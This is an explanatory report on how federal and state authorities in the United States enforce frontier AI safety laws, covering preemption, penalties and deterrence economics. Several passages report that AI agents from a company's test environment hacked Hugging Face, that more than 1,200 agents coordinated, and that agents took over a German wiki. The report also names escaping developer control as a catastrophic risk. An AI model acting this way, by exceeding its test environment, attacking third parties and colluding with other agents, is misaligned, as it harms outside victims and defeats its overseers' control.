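# Several enforcers or one: federal and state enforcement of AI safety rules in the United States

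## Who enforces AI safety rules in the United States

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can take companies to court for the harm they cause. AI safety rules are new, and lawmakers disagree about whether one or both levels of government should enforce them. Some want several enforcers because they think an AI developer will comply better if federal and state officials are both watching. Others want a single enforcer because they expect overlapping enforcement to bring contradictory demands, duplicate penalties and capture, in which an enforcer comes to serve the regulated industry, or another private interest, instead of the public. A third group would write one national standard and let officials at both levels enforce it.

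*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists three states with laws on the most capable, or "frontier", AI models: California, New York and Illinois. The laws bind a small group of companies and share their main thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a *large* frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or it might carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or escape its developer's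 control.

None of the three laws sets an official test that a model must pass. Under California's law, as described in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the company designs and discloses its own safeguards, and government bodies check its claims. The New York and Illinois laws are similar. A state can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own published plan. So an enforcer needs to know what the developer promised and what it did, and the latter is usually much harder to find out.

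### The tools of a state attorney general

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, do most of the enforcing. Voters elect them in 43 states, and the governor, legislature or state supreme court chooses them in the other seven. They defend their states in court and advise state agencies, and they can also investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. They do not report to each other or to the Attorney General of the United States, who heads the federal Department of Justice. When several of them investigate, sue or settle together, lawyers call it a multistate action.

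An investigation usually starts with a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony. Many states call a subpoena issued before a lawsuit a "civil investigative demand." A company that objects can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand, and a state that doesn't get a proper answer can ask a judge to compel one. Subpoenas matter more for AI than for most products because the record of what an unreleased model did during testing exists mainly on the developer's own servers, whereas a state can buy a car and crash-test it.

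California's dispute with OpenAI shows how little a subpoena can produce. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI's test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated and sued in November. The suit also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The case has just begun, and these are one side's allegations. Still, a company with good lawyers can make a subpoena slow and expensive to enforce, and an office with other priorities may give up.

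In a civil suit, the attorney general can ask for an injunction, civil penalties and restitution. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks contempt of court. A civil penalty is money the company pays to the government as punishment, without a criminal conviction. Restitution is money returned to the people who lost it. If the state claims that the company has created a public hazard, it can also ask for abatement, an order to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. The California complaint asks for abatement, an injunction and civil penalties.

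Many cases end in a settlement before a verdict. The company pays and agrees to change its conduct, usually without admitting wrongdoing. If a judge enters the settlement as a court order, it becomes a consent decree, and the state can return to court if the company breaks it. The terms can go well beyond what any statute requires. A settlement with an AI developer could, for example, require an outside monitor or a particular way of isolating models during tests. This gives one official's staff a lot of power in a negotiation, which matters to both supporters and critics of state enforcement.

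### Concurrent and parallel enforcement

"Overlapping enforcement" covers two arrangements that raise rather different problems.

In concurrent enforcement, Congress authorizes both a federal agency and the states to enforce the same federal rule. A typical example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts what websites may collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the rule, and a state attorney general may also sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. The state must notify the FTC of its suit, and the FTC may intervene. While the FTC has its own case pending, no state may sue the same defendant over the same violation. *State Attorney General Enforcement of Federal Statutes* (Andrews 2024), compiled at the Ohio attorney general's office, collects dozens of federal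 provisions that involve state attorneys general, on subjects from product safety to consumer finance, though some concern matters other than the power to sue.

In parallel enforcement, federal and state authorities each apply their own law to the same conduct. After the credit bureau Equifax lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017, the FTC pursued it under federal law while state attorneys general pursued it under their own consumer protection laws. In 2019, Equifax reached a joint settlement of at least $575 million with the FTC, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and most of the state attorneys general. The law did not require them to act together. Any state could have stayed out or brought a follow-on action, which is a case that one enforcer brings after another has already exposed or punished the same conduct.

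The difference matters for the complaint that companies face contradictory demands. Under concurrent enforcement, federal and state officials enforce the same statute. They may interpret it differently, but a state cannot add a duty that Congress left out. Under parallel enforcement, each legislature writes its own duties, so a report that satisfies one state may be too late or not detailed enough for another. Either arrangement can lead to duplicate penalties unless a statute blocks the second suit, as the children's privacy law partly does.

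### Expected penalty and preemption

Whether enforcement changes a company's behavior depends on the chance of being caught and punished as well as the size of the fine. Economists multiply the two to get the expected penalty. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1 million fine faces an expected penalty of $100,000. Doubling either the fine or the chance raises that to $200,000. A second enforcer could therefore add deterrence without any change to the fine, provided it raises the chance of punishment.

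A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue a company must exceed before the state frontier laws treat it as large. That percentage is a crude measure because it leaves out legal costs, bad publicity and the injunction that might come with the fine, each of which may matter more to a large AI company than the fine itself.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, and courts recognize three ways in which it can push state law aside:

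- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into a statute. A 1976 federal law on medical devices, for instance, bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.
- **Field preemption:** Federal law occupies a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state rules, even rules that agree with it. The Supreme Court reached this conclusion about the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012).
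- **Conflict preemption:** A company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court stopped a claim under local law that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices.

A federal standard can also be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. The medical device rule is a ceiling, so states may not require more than the federal government does. Congress can forbid states to write their own standards and still let their attorneys general sue under the federal one. People debating AI preemption often conflate the question of who writes the rules with the question of who enforces them.

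For now, little federal law could preempt the state frontier laws. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in a comparison with American law that state AI laws generally cannot be preempted without an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order targeting them.

### Who can act as of December 2026

No federal statute on frontier AI safety is in force, though members of Congress have proposed several. Federal and state enforcement is therefore parallel rather than concurrent, with each government enforcing its own laws. No federal agency can enforce California's frontier law, and state attorneys general have no federal frontier rule to sue under.

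California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under its penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report a safety incident, or failing to comply with its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

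New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's, but both take effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 California is the only state with a frontier statute in operation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The cut brought New York's penalties close to California's but removed much of their deterrent effect.

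Illinois chose the same amounts in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The act also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which limits the number of enforcers in the state.

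New York and Illinois each divide enforcement of their AI safety laws between an agency and the attorney general. In New York, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, administers the law day to day. In Illinois, the state's emergency management and homeland security agency does. Both can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that operates in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. Larger penalties require a lawsuit by the attorney general.

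The chance of punishment could depend a good deal on whether the attorney general receives incident reports, because an attorney general is unlikely to sue over an incident without seeing the report. An Illinois developer must report a critical safety incident to both the agency and the attorney general. A New York developer reports to the financial services office, which is required only to consider passing the report on to the attorney general.

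Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as covering any developer with users in those states, which in practice means every major developer. On that reading, from January 2027 a large developer that hid a serious incident could owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. The $3 million total would be 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

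If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as those of New York or Illinois, officials in that state can designate them, and developers can then choose to comply with the federal rules instead. Illinois sets further conditions for designation, including equivalent outside audits. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them has violated state law. Legally, this would still be parallel enforcement, because the penalty comes from the state statute. In substance, it would closely resemble concurrent enforcement, though the states would have created it without authorization from Congress.

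Private citizens have almost no role in enforcing the three frontier laws. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations. California has no express bar, but only its attorney general can seek the penalties. California does let employees covered by its whistleblower rules sue over retaliation. The number of public enforcers matters more because hardly anyone else can act on a breach if they do nothing.

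The attorneys general can also use older, broader laws. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP), which applies to AI companies as it does to any other business. California's version, the unfair competition law, covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Its maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million, but a court may count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation of this law and a companion law on false advertising. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the unfair competition law.

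Public nuisance law is older still. It concerns unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety, and governments have used it against the makers of lead paint and opioids. California's courts accepted the theory against paint manufacturers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, ruling that nuisance law does not extend to making and selling a lawful product. Nobody can be confident how a court will apply it to the testing of AI models. The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites both the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute.

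The nearest federal equivalent is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has applied the section to AI products. For example, DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 over claims the agency considered deceptive.

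Section 5 is weak against a first offense, though. The FTC normally has to obtain an order against a company first, and it can seek civil penalties only if the company then violates that order, at up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's quickest way to get refunds for consumers. A state attorney general with a UDAP law can often seek penalties for a first violation, so a state case may cost a developer with a clean record more than an FTC case.

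| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None for the penalty; covered employees may sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Barred |
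| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Attorney general; state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Barred |
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | Usually none for a first offense; $53,088 per violation of an order (2025) | None |
| California unfair competition law | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers | $2,500 per violation | Yes, for people who lost money or property, but only for restitution and injunctions |
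| California public nuisance law | Attorney general and local government lawyers | No set amount; the court can order abatement | Only for people with a special injury of their own |

The White House does not appear in the table because its measures on frontier safety carry no penalties. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

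On September 29 the administration announced an accord with the AI industry, which *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. A separate order that day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the announcement the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

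The federal government has some influence over AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The government can also issue binding orders. On June 12, 2026, CSIS reports, it used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That order restricted who could use the models but gave no agency a safety standard to enforce against Anthropic.

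A voluntary promise can still acquire legal force indirectly. A company that publicly commits to a safety practice and then ignores it may have deceived its customers, which section 5 and the state UDAP laws prohibit. California makes this argument in its complaint, which alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. But an enforcer can use this route only for promises it can see. The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it.

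## The case for several enforcers

State attorneys general are the most vocal supporters of having several enforcers. Large groups of them wrote to Congress three times between May 2025 and September 2026 to defend their power over AI.

In May 2025 a House committee added a clause to a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected. Washington Attorney General Nick Brown argued in a press release that if the federal government was "taking a back seat on AI", it should not stop states from protecting their residents. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

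That autumn, reports circulated that Congress might attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. On November 25, attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories asked congressional leaders to keep it out. They warned of "disastrous consequences", according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block* (2025). Their main argument, as the National Association of Attorneys General summarizes it, was that states can act quickly. States had already passed laws on deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls, and broad preemption would stop them from responding to the next problem. The attorneys general were mostly concerned about harms from consumer products. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) mentions scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI tools that engage children in "highly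 inappropriate ways".

By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the attorneys general were worried about critical infrastructure and national security. This time 26 of them asked Congress to regulate the industry immediately, with expert federal oversight of safety testing and government-led investigations of incidents. Their two conditions were that Congress not preempt state laws and that state officials have full authority to enforce the federal protections (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). They wanted both parallel and concurrent enforcement.

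The attorneys general have disagreed about who should write the rules, but they agree that they should be able to enforce them. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did not sign the November 2025 letter and sent his own, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. In it, he said he would let a strong federal standard displace state rules in most areas, provided that state attorneys general could enforce it. Colorado did join the September 2026 letter.

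One would expect elected officials to think this about their own powers. Two law professors, Margaret Lemos and Zachary Clopton, have less at stake and make a more careful argument.

Lemos (2011), in *State Enforcement of Federal Law*, observes that scholars tended to equate state power with the power to write rules, and so neglected enforcement. A state that can enforce a federal statute can do so more aggressively than the federal agency does and can ask courts to adopt its own interpretation. It keeps this influence even where Congress has preempted the state's own laws. The power also belongs to an unusual official, a generalist who in most states is independent of the governor and the legislature.

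Clopton (2016), in *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, defends overlapping lawsuits, which courts and scholars mostly treat as waste. He applies the reasoning engineers use when they build in spare parts. A second enforcer can catch the first one's mistakes, add staff and money, bring in information, and keep watch on an enforcer that has begun to serve its own interests. He cautions that the enforcers must be different enough to fail in different ways, and that duplicate suits can cancel out the gain. If the concern is that the first enforcer settles for too little, he would let the second sue anyway but deduct what the company has already paid.

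Clopton's article covers overlap between government agencies and private plaintiffs, so applying it to states extends his argument. Clopton (2018) partly does this himself in *Diagonal Public Enforcement*, which studies governments that enforce each other's laws, including states that enforce federal law. He finds theoretical reasons to expect that new enforcers will make enforcement more effective, and weighs them against the risks of overenforcement and incoherence. Neither he nor Lemos measures how much better companies behave.

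### A higher chance of detection

An agency with limited staff misses violations, and another office might find some of them. The best examples come from antitrust, the law against price-fixing and monopolies. In 1976 Congress let state attorneys general sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents and seek three times the damage done.

Conrad (2020), in *In Defense of State Enforcement*, describes two antitrust cases in which a state acted before the federal government. Connecticut, with more than 40 other states and jurisdictions, independently uncovered alleged conspiracies among makers of generic drugs. Texas opened the investigation into Apple and the publishers accused of coordinating e-book prices, and the Department of Justice joined later. Conrad was then an assistant attorney general in Nebraska, so he isn't a neutral source, but the cases are hard to dismiss. He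 also counts more than 150 state antitrust lawyers, who add enforcement capacity without federal funding.

Price-fixing is easier for outsiders to detect because customers pay the higher price and anyone can compare prices over time. When an AI developer skips a safety test, nobody outside the company sees anything unless the model later does damage.

### Cover when the federal enforcer retreats

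A new president can stop enforcing a statute without asking Congress to repeal it. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so they can keep enforcing it.

Lehner (2018), in *Dissenting by Enforcing*, argues that states sue to block federal policies they dislike and pass laws of their own, but seldom think of responding when the federal government decides not to enforce a law. She proposes that they use their consumer protection statutes to do so. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, a violation of another law, including many federal laws, can count as an "unlawful" business practice, so the state can sue under its own statute over conduct that federal officials have decided to ignore.

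Antitrust again offers a precedent. State enforcement grew in the 1980s, partly in response to a decline in federal enforcement under President Reagan. In the case that became *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), states asked the Department of Justice to pursue insurers over alleged boycotts of certain kinds of business and municipal coverage. According to Conrad, the states investigated and sued only because the department had failed to act, and they won favorable rulings at the Supreme Court.

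For frontier AI, this kind of backup would start to matter if Congress created a federal regulator. If a later administration cut that regulator's staff or told it to stop enforcing the rules, states with the power to sue under the federal statute could still bring cases.

If the federal agency writes the detailed safety rules, it can also weaken them, leaving little to enforce for a state that enforces only federal rules. A state with its own statute does not have this problem. That is probably the best reason for the attorneys general to ask for authority to enforce both federal rules and state statutes, though Weiser's version would give them only one of these.

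### Different information and priorities

State and federal enforcers hear from different people. Meetings with parents whose children died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI companions helped shape Weiser's views on chatbots. Conrad similarly argues that state lawyers know local industries and institutions, while federal agencies have economists on staff and a national view. In one study he cites, more than 80% of state antitrust suits involved local markets.

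Local knowledge matters less for frontier models, which are much the same product in every state, but several enforcers can still give people more than one place to take a complaint. In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through her office's whistleblower portal. An engineer who distrusts the current federal administration, or distrusts James, would want another office to report to.

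Political differences work in a similar way. In early August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt some high-risk cybersecurity tests (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). The largely Democratic coalition that wrote to Congress in September focused on legislation. Only Oklahoma, whose attorney general is a Republican, signed both letters. Iowa has no frontier AI law, so Bird's letter also illustrates Lemos's point that an attorney general can act where the state's legislature has not. A company that has won over one party's officials must still deal with the other's, but whether this makes capture less likely is an empirical question.

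### New readings of the law, tested in court

Safety statutes use general words, and nobody knows exactly what they require until a judge applies them. A cautious agency may leave an unsettled question alone for years, but another enforcer can bring it to court.

By Conrad's account, the Department of Justice now rests many of its own cartel cases on *Hartford Fire*, a precedent that the states won. He also gives a counterexample. The department and a group of states sued American Express together over its ban on merchants steering customers toward other cards, and lost on appeal in 2016. The department urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, but several states appealed anyway, and in 2018 the Court ruled for American Express. It held that in certain markets with two groups of customers, such as shoppers and merchants, courts must weigh the effects on both. Confusion over that ruling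 later complicated the department's attempt to block a merger between Sabre and Farelogix, which supply booking technology to airlines.

The risk of a damaging precedent is greatest under concurrent enforcement. If states sue under a federal statute and lose at the Supreme Court, the ruling limits every other enforcer of that statute. Under parallel enforcement, a loss does less damage in other states. If a California court rejects the state's public nuisance claim against OpenAI, New York's courts are free to disagree about New York's law, though lawyers will certainly cite the ruling. A California victory wouldn't bind New York's courts either.

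### An illustration: four enforcers and a skipped test

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much the case for several enforcers depends on how they behave. Suppose a developer gains $5 million by skipping a safety test, and the fine is $20 million. The developer pays the fine at most once, however many offices catch it.

One federal enforcer that detects and punishes 20% of such breaches creates an expected penalty of $4 million, which is less than the developer gains by skipping the test. Suppose three states also each detect 10% of breaches, independently of one another and of the federal enforcer. The developer then escapes only if all four enforcers miss the breach, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%. The chance of punishment is therefore about 42%, and the expected penalty rises to $8.3 million. That is more than the developer gains by skipping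 the test, even though each state detects breaches at only half the federal rate.

| What the enforcers do | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal enforcer acts alone | 20% | $4.0 million | Yes |
| Federal enforcer and three independent states all act | 42% | $8.3 million | No |
| Federal enforcer does nothing; the three states act | 27% | $5.4 million | No |
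| States act only after a federal case | 20% | $4.0 million | Yes |
| Federal enforcer cuts its own detection to 10% because others are watching | 34% | $6.9 million | No |

If the states act only after a federal case and the company pays a single fine, they add no deterrence, because every company they punish was already going to pay. If each of the three states instead collected its own $20 million after every federal case, the expected penalty would be 20% of $80 million, or $16 million. Follow-on actions can therefore deter a company by multiplying the fine. Critics of overlapping enforcement call this duplicate punishment, and Clopton's rule of deducting earlier payments would prevent it. A legislature could get the same effect by setting a fine of $80 million.

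The last row covers a different worry, that an enforcer will relax when it knows others are on duty. In this example, that loses some of the gain from adding enforcers, but the developer still does worse by cheating. Some evidence from securities law suggests that enforcers instead prompt each other to do more. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* reports that, in the view of some scholars, stronger oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, leads investors to bring more suits. But this finding concerns how private plaintiffs react to the regulator, so it leaves open whether a regulator slackens when states are active. Investors might also bring more suits because they are mostly following the regulator's lead, which is the row of the table where extra enforcers add nothing.

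### How independent the states would be

Real enforcers tend to follow one another. Dishman writes in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* that overlapping enforcers would ideally check each other's failures to act, but that in practice they are often drawn to the same large, rich corporations and may bring essentially the same case. The pattern is weaker in antitrust, where a federal commission counted 343 state actions from 1990 to 2006 and found that states brought about two in five without a federal partner. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, all large and famous, so every enforcer will be looking at the same few companies.

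State offices would probably struggle to find breaches on their own. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) concludes that even federal agencies lack the visibility they need into companies that run on opaque algorithms. A state office with a few technology lawyers and no machine-learning engineers is unlikely to do better, and it can't issue a subpoena over a breach it doesn't know about.

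Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Two backup pumps are little use if both draw power from the same cable, and AI enforcers all depend on the same evidence. Suppose that only 25% of skipped tests ever come to light outside the company, through a leak, an accident or a required report, and that no enforcer can act until that happens. When a skipped test does come to light, the federal enforcer acts 80% of the time and each state 40% of the time. Each office alone punishes the same share of breaches as before, 20% for the federal enforcer and 10% for each state. Together, though, the four offices now punish only about 24% of breaches, and the expected penalty is $4.8 million, so the breach is profitable again. Even if all fifty states joined in, the expected penalty could not rise above $5 million, which only matches what the developer gained.

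The argument that states can cover for an inactive federal enforcer holds up better under the same assumptions. If the federal enforcer does nothing, the three states still produce an expected penalty of $3.9 million, almost exactly what the federal enforcer would have achieved alone. States that depend on shared evidence add little to detection when the federal enforcer is active, but they can substitute well for it when it is not.

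The 2026 incidents look more like the shared-evidence version. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its technology was responsible, according to the Republican attorneys general, who cited an interim report from Hugging Face. Outside researchers then found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had been working together since as early as May. The September coalition added that OpenAI disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki site only after news reports about it. In these episodes, the early information came from a victim, researchers and journalists, and the attorneys general responded to it. All of them involved something going visibly wrong, whereas a company that quietly skips a test without causing harm leaves no victim to report it.

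States can make violations more likely to come to light. New York's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours will help from January 2027. It will work best against careless companies, since a company willing to hide a skipped test may also be willing to hide an incident. Whistleblower portals and the independent audits that Illinois will require are more promising against deliberate concealment, because neither relies on management to report its own violations. These gains come from state legislation, however, and a state that could only enforce a federal statute would get them only if Congress had included similar duties.

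Pooling expertise would also help. Georgetown Law recommends a board that can produce forensic evidence ready for trial, along with mechanisms to coordinate federal and state enforcers. If state offices could use such a board, many more of them could bring a competent case against an AI developer. But they would all rely on the same laboratory, so every enforcer could lack evidence if it missed something or a hostile administration closed it. A large state such as California could reduce that risk by paying for its own technical staff, and it would not need many other states to do the same. In the first version of the illustration, with independent detection, the federal enforcer and a single state that caught 10% of breaches would bring the expected penalty to $5.6 million, which is enough to make skipping the test unprofitable.

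## The case for a single enforcer

More enforcers usually mean a higher expected penalty, which supporters of overlapping enforcement see as a benefit. Critics reply that penalties can be too high, and that a state official who pursues a national company may have reasons that have little to do with the national interest.

The best-known critic of state antitrust enforcement is Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who tried and failed to settle the government's antitrust case against Microsoft as its mediator in 2000. He later proposed taking away the states' power to bring antitrust suits, except where a private company could have sued, such as when suppliers fixed the prices they charged the state. Wright (2010), in *The Microsoft-Google Antitrust Wars and Public Choice*, quotes Posner's argument that states won't spend enough to do more than "free ride on federal antitrust litigation",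 which they then make harder to settle, and that they listen too closely to the defendant's competitors.

*The multienforcer approach to securities fraud deterrence* (2010), by the Vanderbilt law professor Amanda Rose, makes a more systematic case for a single enforcer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), fifty states and private investors can all pursue the same company over the same misstatement. Rose would give one federal agency exclusive power over national frauds and reform it so that its incentives match the public's.

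Today's advocates of one national AI regime mostly object to states writing rules for AI models, while Posner and Rose object to states enforcing even the rules that Congress wrote. President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Andy Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. In *Who Regulates AI?*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, warns that a single large state could end up setting the rules for the nation. A federal AI statute that state attorneys general could enforce would therefore address most of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint but very little of Posner's.

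### Worked example: one breach, four fines

*Designing an Efficient Securities-Fraud Deterrence Regime* (Rose, 2017) explains the economic concern about excessive penalties. A civil penalty works like a price, so a company that has to pay for all the harm it does will take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and no others. Because some violations escape detection, the fine for those that are caught has to be larger than the harm.

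Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach does $10 million of harm and that the federal enforcer detects half of such breaches. A $20 million fine then gives an expected penalty of $10 million, equal to the harm. If three states each add their own $20 million fine whenever the federal enforcer acts, the company pays $80 million half the time, so its expected penalty is $40 million, four times the harm.

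| Arrangement | Chance of any fine | Total fines | Expected penalty | Compared with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 50% | $20 million | $10 million | Equal |
| Four enforcers learn of the breach together and each impose a fine | 50% | $80 million | $40 million | 4 times |
| Four enforcers each detect half of breaches independently and impose a fine when they do | 94% | $20 million to $80 million | $40 million | 4 times |
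| Four enforcers detect breaches independently, but the company pays only one fine | 94% | $20 million | $18.8 million | 1.9 times |

Each office in this example sets a sensible fine on the assumption that it is acting alone. Together they give the company a reason to spend up to $40 million to avoid $10 million of harm, or to drop a product that is worth far more to its users than the harm it risks. Letting the company pay only once helps, but the fine is still too high if the four offices search independently. They would catch 94% of breaches, and a $20 million fine is the right size only if half escape, so the fine would have to fall to about $10.7 million.

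Four enforcers is also a small number compared with antitrust, where the Justice Department has counted two main federal agencies, 56 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia, and any number of private plaintiffs who might bring a civil case against one violator.

Rose adds that the states' follow-on actions raise revenue without producing meaningful deterrence. The claim about deterrence is doubtful, since a company that expects follow-on fines will consider them before it breaks the law. It makes more sense if she means that the federal penalty is already high enough and the extra deterrence isn't worth having.

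Over-deterrence in securities markets does harm mostly by worsening the information investors receive. According to Rose, companies that fear a mistaken prosecution withhold useful facts or overwhelm investors with trivial ones. AI developers could react similarly. The state frontier laws penalize large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so each additional enforcer makes a promise legally riskier, and the easiest way to reduce that risk is to promise less.

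### Do the penalties add up to too much for AI?

The states' combined fines are far too small to match the harm from a catastrophe. California's SB 53 counts more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident as catastrophic. At a 50% detection rate, a fine would have to be $2 billion to match $1 billion of harm. The maximum penalties in California, New York and Illinois add up to $3 million for a first violation, or 0.15% of that amount, and $7 million for a later one. A developer might commit several violations in one incident, but closing the gap would take hundreds, each fined the maximum in all three states.

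Smaller breaches are a closer call. Most will never lead to a catastrophe, so the penalty should match only the extra risk they create. If skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion incident by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 million. With 50% detection and maximum fines in all three states, the expected penalty is $1.5 million. The combined maximum fines would therefore over-deter any breach that adds less than 1.5 in a thousand to the risk of such an incident. A late filing could easily be one of these breaches, although the California penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a judge need not impose the maximum.

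The older, broader laws are a more plausible source of excessive penalties. Under California's unfair competition law, 400,000 misleading messages at the maximum of $2,500 each would total $1 billion, and the big AI companies have far more than 400,000 users. Other states could sue over the same messages under their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and victims of an actual catastrophe could also claim damages. A cap in the frontier statutes does not limit these penalties or damages.

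### One state sets policy and others pay

Posner's deeper objection is that a case may benefit one state while its costs fall on others. He calls this "a recipe for irresponsible state action" in an article that the Cato Institute's *51 Antitrust Enforcers 50 Too Many* quotes.

He had the Microsoft antitrust case in mind. Twenty states sued alongside the Justice Department. When the department settled, nine of them and the District of Columbia refused to join and asked the same judge for much tougher restrictions, which would have changed Microsoft's products nationwide. They relied on the same trial and findings, and they conceded that their state-law claims added nothing to federal law. Some of the holdouts had local rivals of Microsoft to please, since Sun and Oracle were based in California and Novell in Utah. Local rivals are a weaker explanation for Iowa, Kansas and West Virginia, which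 also held out.

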